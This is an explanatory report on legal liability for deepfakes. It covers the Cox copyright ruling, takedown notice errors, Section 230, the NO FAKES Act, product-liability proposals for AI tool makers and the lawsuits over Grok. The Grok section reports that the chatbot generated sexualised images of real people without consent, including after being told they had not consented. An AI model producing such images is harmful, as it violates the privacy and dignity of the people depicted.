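Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the majority had limited liability too much. She would have let copyright owners argue that a provider aided and abetted infringement, as plaintiffs can in other civil cases. She thought Cox should still win because a notice identified a connection, not the person using it, so Cox could not have intended to help any particular infringer. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could knowingly sell a connection to someone whose last provider had cut him off after years of piracy. She added that Cox was now free to abandon its warnings. If the warnings worked as well as Cox says, dropping them would increase infringement, although there is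 no sign yet that Cox has dropped them.

Ronald Mann, who analysed the ruling for SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, concluded that copyright owners will not succeed by suing internet providers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the decision may also end claims for aiding and abetting copyright infringement. The damage amounts in the statute are unchanged, and a company still owes them if it copies works itself, markets its service for piracy, or controls the infringement and profits directly from it. The Court removed the threat of damages for a company that knows what its users are doing and does little about it. It has not yet settled how the rule applies to a site that stores infringing files rather than only supplying the connection.

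The effect of *Cox* on deepfake claims against platforms depends largely on how Congress words the law. Thomas reasoned that when Congress wants one party to pay for another's wrong, it ordinarily says so in the statute, and that it did not do this in the Copyright Act. The NO FAKES Act sets out what online services owe when they leave up replicas after a notice, so *Cox* should not weaken its damages. The 2022 law on intimate images and the DEFIANCE Act contain no such rule for platforms, so Thomas's reasoning would probably count against a victim who argued that a platform had helped the man who posted her picture.

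### Removing material on notice

In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress offered online services a safe harbour from damages for their users' copying if they helped to limit it. It was then unclear how far services would be liable for that copying. To qualify, a company that only carries traffic, like Cox, must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances and apply it reasonably. Cox could not use the safe harbour in Sony's case because a court had already ruled, in an earlier suit by another music company, that it had failed to do so.

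A site that stores users' uploads must also remove material promptly after a valid notice from the copyright owner. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the site puts the material back after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Fixed damages are a large part of the arrangement's appeal to sites. A site liable for 10,000 songs would owe at least $7.5 million, and it can avoid that risk by removing material when notified.

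Many takedown notices are wrong. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of about 1,800 requests, drawn at random from more than 108 million that copyright owners had sent to Google's web search over six months. About 4 percent named a page that plainly did not contain the work in question, which would mean some 4.5 million misdirected requests in the whole set. Nearly a third were doubtful, though not necessarily wrong, because of that kind of mismatch, defective paperwork or a use that might have been lawful. In a separate sample from Google's image search, where more of the senders were individuals and small businesses, 70 percent of the requests were doubtful, or 37 percent without one very prolific sender. Deepfake notices will also come mostly from individuals.

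Some people deliberately abuse the copyright notice system. In 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, alleging that they had used dozens of accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to competing sellers.

The 1998 law makes people who knowingly send false notices pay for the damage, but the penalty has rarely cost anyone much. Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music after it had YouTube remove a 29-second clip of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The courts held that Universal had to consider whether the clip was lawful before sending a notice, but that an honest belief that it was unlawful would protect the company even if that belief was mistaken. The case began in 2007 and settled in 2018. One of the few awards, about $25,000 in 2015, went against the press officer of a British campaign group, who had used a notice to take down a student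 journalist's interview with him and never answered the lawsuit.

The NO FAKES Act would set a fixed penalty of almost exactly that sum, $25,000, for a knowingly false notice. The wronged poster would not have to prove a loss, which is hard to do for a blog post or a parody, but would still have to find the sender and prove that the sender knew the notice was false.

Automatic matching makes a different kind of mistake. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with files that copyright owners have supplied, and it made more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about half of one percent of them and won about 60 percent of those disputes, or 2.2 million. The dispute rate may have been low because nearly all the matches were right, or because most uploaders did not bother to object. The fingerprint matching in the NO FAKES Act suits a fake nude, which is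 unlawful wherever it appears, better than a fake political speech, because a news programme that shows the speech to debunk it could trigger the same match.

### Section 230

A platform that ignores a notice about a pirated song risks damages, but Section 230 often protects one that ignores a woman's pleas about a fake nude. This 1996 statute forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of what somebody else has posted. It blocks most claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and emotional distress, the claims a deepfake victim would usually bring. It does not limit intellectual property law, so copyright needed its own safe harbour.

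Courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers the laws, found in most states, that let people sue over the commercial use of their face or name. A federal appeals court in California decided in 2007 that it does not. In 2021 the appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed and let a television newsreader sue Facebook over an advertisement that used her picture. The NO FAKES Act avoids the question by declaring itself an intellectual property law. For a platform, that clause matters more than the dollar amounts, because without it Section 230 would block most claims and the victim would collect nothing from the platform.

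Platforms are also finding it harder to use Section 230 to end cases early. When trial judges refused to dismiss some of the claims against Meta, the owner of Facebook, it argued that it could appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit (2026) held that it could not and dismissed the appeals. In the western states, a platform that loses the Section 230 argument at the start will normally have to settle, or hand over documents and go through a trial before it can appeal. A large damages claim puts more pressure on a company in that position.

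### When deleting is the cheaper choice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, all object that large fixed damages will make services delete satire and news. The trade group's members would pay those damages, but the arithmetic supports the objection.

Suppose a satirical video of a senator earns a platform $10 in advertising, and the senator's office sends a notice. If the platform leaves the video up and a court later decides that it was not satire, the platform owes $25,000 under the NO FAKES Act, even if it has a working removal system. Leaving the video up makes financial sense only if the chance of losing is below one in 2,500. Few lawyers would be that sure a court would consider a video satire, and asking one would cost more than $10. Cutting the damages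 to $750, the copyright minimum, would not help much, because the chance of losing would still have to be below one in 75.

Supporters of the bill reply that it excludes satire and news, charges less to services that act in good faith, and penalises false notices. These protections help the senator's critic less than they seem to. A satirist can rely on the exclusion in court, but the platform decides what to do long before that. Even in the good-faith tier, the platform risks $25,000, which is 2,500 times what the video earns. The penalty for false notices would not apply to a senator who honestly thinks the video is a malicious fake.

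Congress could fix much of this by changing when a service is liable, without changing the damages amounts. The bill already limits a service's liability to actual damages if the service reasonably believes that a video is not a digital replica. If the same limit applied when a service reasonably believes that a video is satire or news, the platform could leave the senator's video up. Victims of fake nudes would lose nothing, because the exclusions for satire and news do not cover sexually explicit replicas.

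The objection is weaker for intimate images, since hardly anyone has a lawful reason to publish a fake nude of a real person. But people can still misuse a removal system by claiming that an ordinary picture is intimate, and the Take It Down Act has no counter-notice process and no penalty for false requests. In March 2025, while the bill was before Congress, President Trump told lawmakers, perhaps in jest, that he would use it for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

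### Suing the maker of the tool

Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) accept in *Deepfake Liability* that neither users nor platforms are good targets. Users are numerous, hard to identify and usually unable to pay damages, especially if they are teenagers, and Section 230 protects the platforms. The paper instead proposes holding the companies that build generative AI tools liable under the law that already covers dangerous cars and drugs.

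In American product liability law, a product has a design defect if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. Most courts let bystanders sue as well as buyers if the maker could have foreseen the harm to them. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that an AI tool is defective if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people anonymously, instantly and without leaving a trace. They suggest that the tool could mark each sexual image so that investigators can trace it to the account that made it, and could make sexual images only from written descriptions, not from uploaded photographs. A company that had taken these precautions would owe nothing even if somebody got around them.

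The victim could claim compensation or the company's profits. The scholars describe two measures of those profits, the money the company saved by leaving out the safeguards and, more severely, everything it earned from the unsafe product. Neither measure depends on how many people shared the image, so both are appropriate for a defendant that doesn't control the sharing.

The proposal has legal weaknesses, several of which its proponents acknowledge. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as one in 2025. A company can argue that the user caused the harm, not its tool. The proponents answer that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable even if a child pulls the trigger. Product liability also tends to require a physical injury, and a deepfake victim's injury is mostly emotional. She would also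 have to prove that injury, a burden that fixed damages are meant to remove.

Traceability would help with identification, which mattered far more in the earlier example than counting every copy. A mark in the file would raise the chance of identifying whoever made the deepfake, though not the thousands who passed it on. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues concede that determined users can strip the mark out, but expect a little extra trouble and the fear of exposure to stop most casual users, such as schoolboys.

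Fear of a product liability suit would not lead companies that want the business of making fake nudes, such as ClothOff, to add safeguards. Nothing an American court can do has deterred ClothOff's owners. Some companies also release their models for anybody to download and alter. The scholars would ask these companies to forbid users to remove the safeguards, but would not hold a company liable if users did so anyway, which again leaves the victim with an anonymous defendant. They also doubt that courts would apply their theory to political deepfakes, because harm to an election has no single victim and political speech has strong constitutional protection.

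### Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok's maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, is now part of SpaceX and has been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It is a rich American company with a known address, so the lawsuits that followed are the best available test of whether victims can make a tool's maker pay.

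*Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the first class action. On January 2 a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she discovered that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued as Jane Doe on January 23, on behalf of everyone in the country whom Grok had shown in a sexualised image without consent. Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and misuse of her likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had also argued in her own suit that Grok was a defective product.

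| Case | Brought by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California class action, January | Adults in sexualised images | Judge refused in September to pause it or move it to Texas |
| California class action, March | Minors whose photographs users turned into abuse images | No public ruling on the merits |
| Minnesota, over its ban on tools for making fake nudes | xAI | Judge refused in September to suspend the law |
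| London High Court | Jess Asato, a member of Parliament | Company filed its defence in October |
| California, November 18 | Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com | Just filed |
| State lawsuits, November 23 | Virginia and Oregon | Just filed |

None of these courts seems to have decided whether Grok is a defective product or whether Section 230 protects its maker. So far the company has mainly disputed where and when the California case should be heard. It relied on X's terms of service, and the plaintiffs replied that one of them had opened his account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes, KQED reported. The judge kept the case in California, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, and the plaintiffs have kept their pseudonyms.

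Section 230 covers content that someone else provides, but Grok made these images itself at users' request. Responsibility for Grok's images is also in dispute in London, under British privacy and data protection law. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports the company's argument that it did not decide what users asked for. Asato, who is suing over images and a video depicting her being drugged with chloroform, answers that the company has admitted to rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and to publishing the results from an account it controls. If an American court found that the company had done this, it would be hard to treat the company as a host for other people's work.

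The company also argues that some of the images it left online were so obviously artificial that they could not invade Asato's privacy. That defence could matter under the American bills, which cover only realistic images. The fixed $150,000 in the 2022 law applies to nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not cover a picture of Jane Doe in a bikini, however convincing. The NO FAKES Act would cover the picture, because a replica under that bill does not have to be sexual.

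One of Doe's claims does carry a fixed sum. California's statute on the use of a person's likeness sets a minimum of $750 per person, so a class of 100,000 people would be owed at least $75 million without proving any loss, if they showed that xAI used their likenesses to sell or advertise something. As in the Illinois face-scan cases, the total would depend on the number of victims, not on how widely each picture spread.

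Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes, alleges that several accounts replied to her photograph on X with public requests to Grok, which posted images that removed her hijab and showed her in lingerie. She could have tried to unmask those accounts. Like the other plaintiffs, she instead sued xAI, a single defendant with money, rather than many users who probably have little. In July, xAI itself sued a man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out that victims were suing xAI over the same kind of material.

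### How the company responded

In mid-January xAI restricted image editing and said it would block pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Fear of damages can explain only part of this, because Jane Doe had not yet sued and no court had threatened the company with a particular sum. The company also faced a public outcry, and California opened an investigation the same month. The restrictions did not satisfy the attorney general of Washington, D.C., and 34 colleagues from other states and territories. Later in January they demanded that xAI delete the images it had already made and let people stop Grok from editing their posts (D.C. Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

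The restrictions did not work well either. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when reporters told it that the people had not consented. The January restrictions may help the plaintiffs in the lawsuits because they suggest that a safeguard was available within weeks, though the February tests may help the company if it can show that a reliable safeguard is hard to build.

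Virginia and Oregon, the first states to sue, accuse SpaceX of more than carelessness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, reports their claim that it misled the public about Grok's safety and promoted a "spicy mode" that could turn an existing photograph into a nude. The file-sharing companies in *Grokster* were liable because they promoted infringement. Courts do not have to apply that copyright rule to deepfakes, but if the states prove their allegation, SpaceX would have trouble comparing itself to Cox, which told its customers not to infringe.

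Minnesota's law may give the clearest evidence of whether per-instance fines change how toolmakers behave. Since August 1 it has banned apps and websites that let people make sexual images of others without consent, with fines of $500,000 each, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI challenged the ban in court with the Justice Department's support. Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026) reports that Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and noted that xAI does not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. Companies can restrict a feature in a single state, as Google did when it left Illinois out of a face-matching feature it offered elsewhere. If Grok's image editing becomes stricter in Minnesota than in Wisconsin, the fines will be the most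 likely reason.
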